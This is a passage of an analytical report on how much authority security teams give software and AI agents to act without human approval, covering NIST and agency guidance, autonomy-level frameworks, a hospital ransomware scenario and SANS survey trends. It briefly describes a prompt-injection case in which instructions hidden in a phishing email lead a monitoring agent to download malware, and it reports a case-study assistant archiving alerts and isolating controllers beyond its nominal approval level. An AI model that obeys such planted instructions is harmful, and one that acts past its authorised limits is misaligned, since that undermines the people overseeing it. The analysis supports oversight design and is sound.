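Of the five controls, only the integrity control requires an automatic response to a violation, and an organization can choose an audit alert instead of a shutdown. NIST also lets organizations omit this control from some high-impact systems. A system's impact level is the highest of its ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability, so a hospital's scheduling system could be high-impact only because it must stay available. In that case, the hospital may drop the integrity control if a risk assessment supports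 it. Organizations may also leave out a control that could endanger people, but if the system still needs the protection, they have to provide it another way.

NIST tells organizations to consider whether automatically disabling a system would conflict with their plans for keeping essential work going. But its examples of violations include software errors that could endanger people, so leaving a system on can also be dangerous.

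### Agency guidance on SOAR and AI agents

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) gives more practical advice. Agencies from the US, the UK, Canada, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, the Czech Republic and Singapore co-signed it, according to IC News' *NSA and partners publish SIEM and SOAR implementation guidance*.

The agencies' examples of automated responses include quarantining a system, blocking traffic and revoking credentials, but the agencies don't specify which should wait for approval. They warn that badly configured software may mistake normal behavior for an incident, isolate the systems involved and disrupt services. A security team needs at least several weeks of records from its own network to recognize normal behavior. If an attacker is already in the network during those weeks, the team could record the attacker's activity as normal.

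The agencies also say that SOAR will "never replace human incident responders". An organization still needs people to handle incidents and decide which responses to automate, developers to assess how those responses could affect its software, and legal or compliance experts to check the consequences. The agencies consider SOAR usually unsuitable for organizations without an experienced security team. But those organizations could gain the most from automation, because they may also have nobody available to approve an action at night. Hiring an outside provider would help, though the agencies caution that outsiders may miss subtle signs of an attack because they don't know the network as well.

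Six agencies from five countries released *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) on May 1, 2026 (CISA, 2026). According to Cybersecurity Dive, the guidance recommends human approval for actions "where the cost of error is high", such as resetting systems, sending data out of the network (network egress) and deleting critical records. The law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, describes the test as whether an action is high-impact or irreversible.

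The three examples don't include isolating a computer. The closest is resetting a system, which also interrupts anyone using it. The list applies to AI agents in general. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave similar advice for agents in cyber defense. It recommended starting with lower-risk uses and keeping human approval for "high-impact or sensitive actions", but left each organization to decide what counts as high-impact.

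AI agents can also be manipulated by instructions hidden in the material they read, a risk that fixed playbooks mostly avoid. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an attacker hiding instructions in a phishing email, which cause an agent monitoring the mailbox to download malware. Security agents are particularly exposed because they must constantly read material from attackers. Human approval could stop the download, but only if the request shows the approver what the agent is about to do.

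### Two scales with different meanings

*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) proposes five levels of autonomy, numbered from 0 to 4, as does Ghanem.

| Level | Mohsin and colleagues | Ghanem |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Analysts do everything by hand | A person acts, perhaps using information from software |
| 1 | AI ranks alerts and recommends actions | Software proposes an action; a person decides and carries it out |
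| 2 | Software does routine work but waits for approval of critical actions | Software acts once a person has approved that particular action |
| 3 | AI carries out defined tasks alone; analysts supervise and handle exceptions | Software acts alone within agreed limits; a person can stop it and later checks a sample |
| 4 | AI runs most of the SOC; analysts audit it | Software acts alone; people find out afterwards or not at all |

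The scales look alike but differ at Level 2. In Mohsin and colleagues' example, Level 2 software starts isolating a computer as soon as it detects malware, and waits for confirmation only if the target is a critical server or a privileged account. Under Ghanem's Level 2, a person approves every action. Two hospitals could therefore both report Level 2 even though only one requires a person to approve isolating an ordinary computer.

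Mohsin and colleagues calculate the right amount of autonomy from the task's complexity, its risk and the analysts' trust in the AI, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

autonomy = 1 − (w₁ × complexity + w₂ × risk) × (1 − trust)

The weights w₁ and w₂ set how heavily complexity and risk count. A result between 0.4 and 0.6 means Level 2, and one between 0.7 and 0.8 means Level 3.

Suppose both weights are 0.5, complexity is 0.6 and trust is 0.5. Under the formula, an office computer with a risk of 0.4 scores 0.75, which is Level 3, while a hospital ward's computer with a risk of 1 scores 0.6, which is Level 2. If trust rises to 0.7, the ward's computer scores 0.76 and also moves to Level 3.

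Trust in this formula can rise because the AI makes fewer mistakes, which could justify removing the ward's review. But it also rises when the AI's explanations improve, so the ward could lose its review while the AI makes as many mistakes as before. At complete trust, the formula gives full autonomy however high the risk. It also has no term for the harm caused by waiting, which is often the main reason to act without approval.

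Ghanem uses five criteria instead:

- **Consequence:** how much harm a wrong action would do.
- **Reversibility:** whether, and how fast, staff can undo it. Ghanem considers this the most important.
- **Time:** whether a competent person could review the case before it is too late.
- **Verifiability:** whether a check exists that doesn't depend on the AI that wants to act.
- **Adversarial exposure:** whether an attacker can influence the evidence.

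Enrichment can reach Level 4 because it changes nothing on the network. Blocking an address can reach Level 3 if the block expires automatically. At Level 3, an accountable person agrees in advance on an "action envelope", a standing authorization limited to reversible actions with bounded harm. Actions outside the envelope need approval first, and the software is not allowed to take them if there is no time to get it.

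Ghanem's rules differ slightly from this description because they also allow Level 3 for an irreversible action if an independent check supports it and there is no time for review. Permanently deleting a file that a reliable scanner had identified as malware could satisfy the rules, even though it doesn't fit the envelope.

### Isolating a hospital workstation

Suppose an alert at 2 a.m. suggests that ransomware is running on a computer that nurses use at their station to check medication orders. They can manage without it for a while by using paper copies or walking to another ward.

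| Source | Can software isolate the computer without approval? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Yes, if the hospital chooses | Whether care can continue without the computer |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners, on SOAR | Yes, if skilled staff have configured the software for that hospital | The security team's experience |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners, on AI agents | No, if a mistake would be costly | What the hospital considers costly |
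| Mohsin and colleagues | Yes, at Level 2 or 3, unless the hospital treats the computer as critical | Risk, complexity and trust |
| Ghanem | Yes, if automatic restoration exists and the hospital has tested it | Mainly reversibility and time |

All five would let software isolate an unimportant computer in the billing office if the hospital had prepared properly. They differ more over a server that holds patient records. Mohsin and colleagues would require human approval at Level 2, and the agencies' advice on AI agents would also require it if a mistake would have serious consequences. Ghanem could allow automatic isolation of the server if the hospital had tested restoring it and limited the possible harm.

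The ward's computer falls between these cases, and each of the two research frameworks contains conflicting guidance on it. Mohsin and colleagues let Level 3 software isolate infected computers but also want it to refer critical incidents to a person, and ransomware on a hospital ward could fall under both rules.

Under Ghanem's rules, the computer qualifies for Level 3 if staff can restore it quickly and the ransomware is spreading too fast for a review. It also qualifies for Level 1, where a person decides, if isolating it by mistake could hurt a patient and no independent check confirms the infection. Ghanem doesn't explain which rule takes priority. The levels are meant as maximums, so the lower one seems the natural choice, but the ransomware would then keep spreading until somebody decided.

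Level 3 also requires a person who can stop the software in real time. The hospital doesn't meet that condition at 2 a.m. if its security staff are asleep, even though that is when waiting for approval would take longest. It could meet the condition by giving its night IT desk or an MDR provider the authority to cancel an isolation.

Some hospital computers also control physical equipment, such as scanners. Ghanem's framework deals with software and leaves these systems for separate treatment.

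Following NIST's preference for the least disruptive action, the hospital's software could instead cut the computer's connections to everything except the medication system and alert the on-call analyst. The nurses could still see their orders, and the ransomware would have fewer places to spread. If the medication system were vulnerable, though, the hospital might still need to isolate the computer completely.

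### Hours that nobody can restore

Ghanem writes that reversibility "converts an error into a cost", which is true when a laptop is disconnected by mistake and its owner loses an afternoon's work. But reconnecting a hospital ward's computer at 5 a.m. doesn't restore the three hours nurses spent working around the outage. If a doctor lowered a prescription at 3 a.m. and a nurse gave the old dose from a paper copy, reconnection doesn't undo that either.

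Ghanem partly allows for this by requiring that staff can reverse the action within a time the organization can tolerate. But a test of the automatic restoration may measure only the last step, after someone or something has noticed the mistake and decided to release the computer. If reconnecting takes 30 seconds but nobody looks at the case until 6 a.m., the ward still goes without the computer for four hours.

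Suppose a wrongful isolation costs $1,000 an hour, and waiting for review during a real attack costs $20,000. If the hospital releases the computer after 15 minutes, a mistake costs $250, so under the earlier rule the software should act without review when the chance of a real attack exceeds about 1.2%. If the release takes eight hours, the isolation is just as reversible, but a mistake costs $8,000 and the threshold rises to about 29%.

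The number of computers an action affects also matters, as it did with McAfee's faulty update. If one bad detection rule isolates every computer on the ward, a nurse can't switch to another nearby, even if staff could easily reverse each isolation. A hospital's envelope should therefore limit how many computers software can isolate in one area, as well as which ones.

Closing an alert is an even harder case for the reversibility test, because reopening it is easy but doesn't undo the damage from a missed attack. At Level 4, Ghanem allows software to rank alerts, with audits for drift in the ranking. If analysts never reach the bottom of the list, ranking the alert for a real attack there has the same effect as closing it. In Mohsin and colleagues' case study, the AI archived alerts it classified as harmless even though it officially worked at Level 2.

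Waiting can also do permanent harm, since a hospital can't take back patient records once an attacker has copied them.

The low-regret test from the state government pilot comes closer to measuring what matters, because it is based on how much legitimate activity would stop, not whether staff could restart it. For the ward, the hospital would need to know how long nurses can safely work without the computer and how long a mistaken isolation would likely last. If nurses can manage for an hour and the software always releases the computer after 15 minutes, isolating it without approval is much easier to defend, although a real attack could resume after the release.

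NIST notes that an incident response exercise can measure how the response itself affects operations and people. A hospital could disconnect a ward's computer during a planned drill, with extra staff present, to find out in advance whether the paper copies are up to date and how long the release takes.

### Evidence that the levels improve results

The NIST and SOAR guidance gives reasons for its recommendations, but no measurements of how often automated responses disrupt services or whether following the recommendations reduces those disruptions. The two research papers also don't establish that using their proposed autonomy levels improves results.

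Mohsin and colleagues offer a case study in a simulated port with 55 virtual machines. Four attackers tried to disrupt depth sensors, a conveyor belt and an autonomous train, while ten defenders worked with an AI assistant called CyberAlly. The assistant mostly operated at Level 2, with more freedom for low-risk tasks as analysts came to trust it. The paper reports these improvements:

| Measure | Before | With CyberAlly |
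|---|---|---|
| False positives | 70% | 35% |
| Time to investigate | 3 hours | 1 hour |
| Mean time to respond | 8 hours | 90 minutes |

These figures could show that the assistant was useful, but they don't compare one level with another. Much of the time saved came from collecting logs and connecting events, which the assistant could also have done at Level 1. The developers trained CyberAlly on data from five of these exercises, and the paper doesn't make clear whether those five included the ones it was tested in. If so, the assistant may have had an advantage that it wouldn't have against a new attack.

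The analysts also reversed some blocks that the assistant had made unintentionally. Mohsin and colleagues don't report how many there were or how long they lasted, the information a hospital would most need. In the simulated train exercise, where a mistake would hurt nobody, the assistant isolated the controllers that ran the equipment before suggesting an inspection.

Ghanem reports no new experiment and presents the framework's main claims as hypotheses. The paper cites a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, as evidence of what software can do alone. AI systems working without human help found 54 of the 63 software flaws planted by the organizers and produced accepted patches for 68% of those they found. This supports letting AI search for flaws in a test environment, where a mistake doesn't disconnect anyone, but it is much weaker evidence for letting AI isolate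 computers on a hospital ward.

One of Ghanem's hypotheses is that when there are many actions, checking a sample of them afterwards will catch more errors than approving each one beforehand, because of approval fatigue. Earlier research on people supervising automation makes this plausible. The hypothesis would be refuted if approvers still caught the same share of errors as their workload grew.

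When an error is caught also matters to the ward. An approver who catches 40% of wrongful isolations prevents those outages, while a later reviewer who catches 60% can only shorten the resulting outages. A fair trial would run the same attacks and false alarms under both arrangements and compare the hours of work lost, the damage from real attacks, and the number of errors caught.

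## Whether the line is moving: surveys repeated over time

Tracking whether organizations are letting software do more without approval requires repeating the same survey question over time, and few surveys of security teams do this. The training organization SANS runs several that do. They show a large rise in the use of AI, but no clear rise in the share of organizations that let software respond to attacks by itself.

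### Automated response in 2024 and 2025

The *SANS 2024 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2024) found that 16% of organizations had fully integrated automated response into their operations and 64% had partly integrated it. In the *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025), the shares were 13% and 66%. The share responding to confirmed threats within seconds fell from 8% to 3%.

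Whether these changes mean anything depends on how many people answered. The 2024 survey had almost 400 respondents, but its exact percentages for response times fit 348 answers, so some people probably skipped that question. Lemon gives no total for 2025, but the counts and percentages for industries and regions imply about 294 respondents.

If a and b are the shares in the two years, and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of answers, the 95% margin of error on the change is

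1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n₁ + b(1 − b)/n₂).

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated response fully integrated | 16% | 13% | −3 points | ±5.4 points |
| Automated response partly integrated | 64% | 66% | +2 points | ±7.4 points |
| Response within seconds | 8% | 3% | −5 points | ±3.5 points |

The first two changes could easily be due to chance. The true change in full integration could be anything from a fall of about eight points to a rise of about two. Each survey would have needed roughly 1,060 respondents for a three-point change to exceed the margin of error.

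The fall in the share of organizations reporting a response within seconds is too large to be sampling error, but SANS also changed the question. In 2024 it asked how quickly organizations could "start scoping and containment". In 2025 it asked about the time "between initial detection and scoping/containment", which some people may have read as the time to finish. A team whose software starts work in five seconds and contains the threat in ten minutes could have given a different answer each year. The combined share responding within seconds or minutes fell from 50% to 43%, which is within the margin of error.

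The mix of respondents may have changed too. Full integration is most common in large enterprises, where Lemon puts it at 24% or more. Suppose it is 24% in large enterprises and 9% everywhere else. A sample with 45% large enterprises would then show about 16%, and one with 30% would show 13.5%, even if no company had changed anything.

Lemon suggests that caution about false positives and business disruption explains the lower figure for full integration. The share of respondents naming false positives as a main challenge did rise from 64% to 73%, more than chance would explain. That would be a good reason to hold back, but full integration may not have fallen at all.

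It is also unclear how much authority "fully integrated" implies. On a separate question in the 2024 survey about how organizations respond to threats, only 8% said they use fully automated systems, half the share that reported full integration. A team that connects its response software to every security tool but still approves each isolation could truthfully report full integration without reporting fully automated response. The 8% is probably closer to the share that lets software respond without review, but the 2025 report has no matching figure.

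SANS is due to present the third edition of the survey on December 9, 2026 (SANS, 2026). If the sample is the same size as in 2025, the share reporting full integration would have to reach about 19% to show a clear rise from 13%.

### The 39% in the SANS AI survey

SANS also surveys security teams about AI. *SANS 2024 AI Survey* (Edmonson and Bromiley, 2024) found that 49% used it for automated incident response, and *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) found that 39% did. The two figures may not count the same people, so the ten-point difference may not reflect a real decline.

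The 49% covers only organizations that already used AI, which were 43% of the 2024 sample, so it equals about 21% of all respondents. Bromiley doesn't specify whether the 39% covers all 536 respondents in 2026 or only the 78% who use AI. Even if it covers only users, it equals about 30% of the sample. The use of AI for automated response may therefore have grown even though the published percentage fell.

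This isn't good evidence of a rise either. Bromiley describes all 536 respondents as working for organizations that use AI or plan to, although the same report lists 4% as having no plans to adopt it. Excluding organizations that neither used AI nor planned to would raise the 2024 figure from 21% to about 26%. The 2026 report also doesn't include the question's text, so the wording may have changed.

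The SANS (2025) figure for the year in between doesn't help establish a trend. SANS reported that 26% use AI to respond to incidents, without specifying whether that is a share of all respondents or only of those who use AI. "Respond" is also broader than "automated incident response", since it includes analysts who only ask AI for advice.

*A SOC Leader's Guide to the 2026 SANS AI Survey* (2026), by Swimlane, which sells security automation, treats the 39% as a measure of how far practitioners trust AI to act. It also concludes that only 37% trust AI, because 63% reported significant shortcomings in how it detects or responds to threats. But someone can find faults in a tool and still trust it with laptops, or find none because they haven't looked.

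In Bromiley's more direct measure of autonomy, 7% of organizations using AI called their deployment "fully autonomous", meaning that AI operates with very little oversight. The 7% may be somewhat low because respondents apparently had to choose one description, and a team whose autonomous tool was also essential to its security could have chosen "mission-critical" instead. There is no earlier figure to compare it with.

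Respondents also named the areas in which they were confident in AI's decisions without human involvement. About 37% chose incident response, but only 30% chose confirming that a threat is real. This order is odd because a sound response depends on correctly identifying a threat. Some respondents may have had in mind software that acts alone once a person has confirmed the attack, in which case an analyst would already have reviewed it.

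As AI use has grown, the share of respondents reporting significant shortcomings has risen from 39% in 2024 to 45% in 2025 and 63% in 2026. In the latest survey, about two-thirds said AI guidance had led their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year, and 9% said it had happened more than 20 times. Heavier use could explain the rise even if the tools didn't get worse, since a team that asks AI more questions will see more wrong answers.

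Few teams measure how accurate their AI is. Only 25% track the share of real threats it catches, and 17% formally track its false-positive rate, while 45% track time and cost savings. A team that measures only savings could give its AI more authority after a year of large savings without knowing how often it was wrong.

### Using AI and letting it act

The annual SANS survey of security operations centers (SOCs) shows the same growth in use. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that 79% of the 444 respondents used AI or machine-learning tools. 36% of respondents had made the tools a defined part of the SOC's work, and 43% used them without a defined role.

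Neither number measures how much authority AI has to act on its own. The 79% includes an analyst who pastes a suspicious command into a chatbot, and the 36% includes a SOC that uses AI only to summarize every alert for an analyst. The informal users might even rely on AI more heavily, if they follow its advice without checking it and have no rules for when they must.

Crowley found that 38% of respondents use vendors' AI products without customizing them, compared with 42% the previous year, according to SANS (2025). A four-point fall would be within sampling error even if both surveys had 444 respondents. The vendor's choices probably matter a good deal to teams that don't customize, because a product's default permission to act may stay in place.

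The older SANS surveys on automation, which ran from 2019 to 2024, also don't show whether a person reviews the automated actions. The 52% of organizations that had automated phishing response in 2024 may still have had someone approve each deletion.

Many organizations also still rely on fixed rules, which figures for AI use don't include. In Lemon's surveys, the share using predefined playbooks to automate their response rose from 74% to 76%, and the share using machine learning rose from 35% to 36%.

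### What organizations plan and what they do

In the Tines survey, 91% of respondents (about 64 of 70 people) plan to give AI more autonomy in 2027, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

Security teams don't always carry out their plans. Crowley found that 24% of respondents have a cloud-based SOC and 34% expect to have one within 12 months. But in three consecutive SANS survey cycles, more respondents planned the move than made it. Crowley attributes the gap to unsettled questions about where data may be stored, who will run the new tools, and how to connect them to older systems.

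Lemon's surveys show a similar gap. In 2024, 75% of respondents expected automation's role in detection and response to grow moderately or significantly over the next few years. A year later, the share with fully integrated automated response had risen little, if at all, while the share expecting such growth had risen to 84%. The 2024 forecast may still prove correct, because the period it covers has not ended.

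But plans to adopt AI did largely come true, though more slowly than organizations expected. In the 2024 AI survey, 43% of organizations used AI for security and another 38% planned to. If they had all followed through, the total would have been 81%. The actual share was 50% in 2025 and 78% in 2026. The samples differ, however, and the 2026 one may have favored organizations interested in AI.

Organizations might give AI more autonomy quickly, or they might put it off. Moving a SOC to the cloud is a large project with a budget, while letting software isolate laptops may require changing only one setting. The change can even happen without a plan, as when Microsoft changed Defender's default to full automation. But changing the setting safely requires finding out what each machine does and who owns it, which is as easy to postpone as a cloud migration.

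The 91% also counts any increase in autonomy, however small. Letting AI look up addresses for one more type of alert would qualify, so all 64 people could follow through in 2027 without any of their employers letting software disable an account.

### The argument from speed

The main argument for removing approvals is that attacks now move faster than people can approve a response. Trent (2026), in *We're Still Running 1990 Incident Response in a 2026 World*, complains that response procedures still assume a person at every step: reading the alert, finding how far the attack has spread, isolating the machine, deleting the malware and restoring from backup. Jones (2026), in *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response*, reports that researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks warned that security teams will need structural changes to handle the workload.

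Defenders are slow compared with some attacks. In Lemon's 2025 survey, 51% of organizations typically took hours or longer to respond to a confirmed threat. In 2021, the NCSA intruder took only two minutes to start probing other machines, so even an attack that doesn't use the latest AI can advance before anyone approves a response.

AI may make this more common. Bromiley found that 45% of organizations had confirmed an AI-enabled attack in the past year and another 33% suspected one. About half of the practitioners expected autonomous AI to find and exploit flaws faster than people can. But the first two figures don't measure how fast the attacks were, and the last is a forecast. AI can make a phishing email more convincing, for example, without speeding up the rest of the attack.

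Approval also isn't always the slowest part of a response. Lemon (2024) cites figures from Google's security team in which attackers have a head start of at least ten days before defenders respond. If approval then takes eight hours, as it did in the state government pilot, removing it shortens the intruder's stay by about 3%. This makes little difference if the intruder has been copying files all that time, but if they are about to start encrypting files, those eight hours could determine whether the company can keep operating.

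In the earlier calculation, faster attacks raise D, the extra loss from waiting for review, and so lower the threshold for acting immediately. If D doubles for the hypothetical payment server, the threshold falls from 40% to 25%.

An alert with a 10% chance of being real would still not justify disconnecting the server unless D reached $1.8 million, six times the original figure. Halving the false alarms would be a more promising way to close the gap, because it would raise the chance that each alert is real, and it would also help with slow attacks. Speed hardly matters to the decision for the invented laptop, because its threshold was already only 2.4%.

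Fast action is useful only where the alert is reliable enough and the organization can tolerate a mistake. This is a fair reply to the argument from speed, but teams can use it as an excuse for doing nothing. If attacks on payment servers really cause six times as much damage while an analyst is deciding, a team that keeps its old threshold is also making a mistake.

An attack can also be too fast for automation to help. Suppose software contains an attack after two minutes, roughly the time Defender took at QNET, and an analyst would take 30. Suppose too that the damage builds evenly until the attack is complete.

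| Time the attack needs | Damage done when software acts | Damage done when the analyst acts | Damage that acting at once prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 6% | 6% |
| 30 minutes | 7% | 100% | 93% |
| 2 minutes | 100% | 100% | None |

Removing the approval step helps most in the middle case. Against the two-minute attack, the organization would do better to limit in advance what one stolen account can reach, or to prevent the attack.

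The argument from speed is also weakest for the task that vendors often recommend automating first, which is closing false positives and low-severity alerts. Swimlane advises starting there and keeping software away from the chief executive's account, which is sensible advice for limiting disruption. Closing a harmless alert in 89 seconds instead of an hour doesn't stop an attack, but it gives analysts more time for the alerts that matter. The risk is that the software will dismiss a real threat, and working faster doesn't make that less likely.

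### Three ways the line can move

"Organizations are delegating more to software" can describe three different changes.

| Change | Example | What would measure it |
|---|---|---|
| More organizations delegate an action | A second hospital lets software isolate laptops | The share of organizations that allow it, action by action |
| An organization delegates more actions | The first hospital also lets software disable accounts | Each organization's list of permitted actions, year by year |
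| Software handles more cases of an action already delegated | The first hospital's software isolates laptops on weaker evidence | The share of cases that nobody reviews first |

Lemon's surveys come closest to measuring how many organizations let automation act without human review, and they show no clear change. Darktrace's 14% is a single data point, so it can help show a trend only if the company asks the same question again.

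Organizations can delegate a growing range of actions to automation. In 2025 and 2026, Microsoft added automatic removal of similar emails, isolation of workstations and restrictions on systems with known flaws. The availability of these features does not show how many customers have accepted them.

Growth in the number of cases is the hardest to see from outside, and it could be the largest of the three. Suppose 130 of 1,000 organizations let software close alerts, and each receives 10,000 alerts a year. If the share that software closes rises from 10% to 50%, unreviewed closures rise from 130,000 to 650,000, but a survey that counts organizations would report 13% both times. Sophos's 52% is the right type of measurement because it is based on cases, but showing a trend would require the same figure for an earlier year.

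The number of automated cases can also rise without organizations delegating more. If twice as many scanners probe NCSA's network next year, its router will block twice as many addresses under the same rules. The share of cases handled without review is a better measure of delegation than the total, but it can also change if the mix of alerts changes.

The risk also depends on why the software handles more cases. The added cases may be as reliable as the old ones if the vendor has improved its detector, but they will be less reliable if the customer has only lowered the confidence threshold. Suppose software isolates 100 laptops a month and 99 of the isolations are right. The team then lowers the threshold, which adds 100 isolations a month, of which 93 are right. Accuracy falls only from 99% to 96%, but mistakes rise from one a month to eight. That is probably a good trade for laptops. But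 if the same setting covers servers that nobody has tagged, the software can now isolate those at lower confidence too, even though the team never discussed it.
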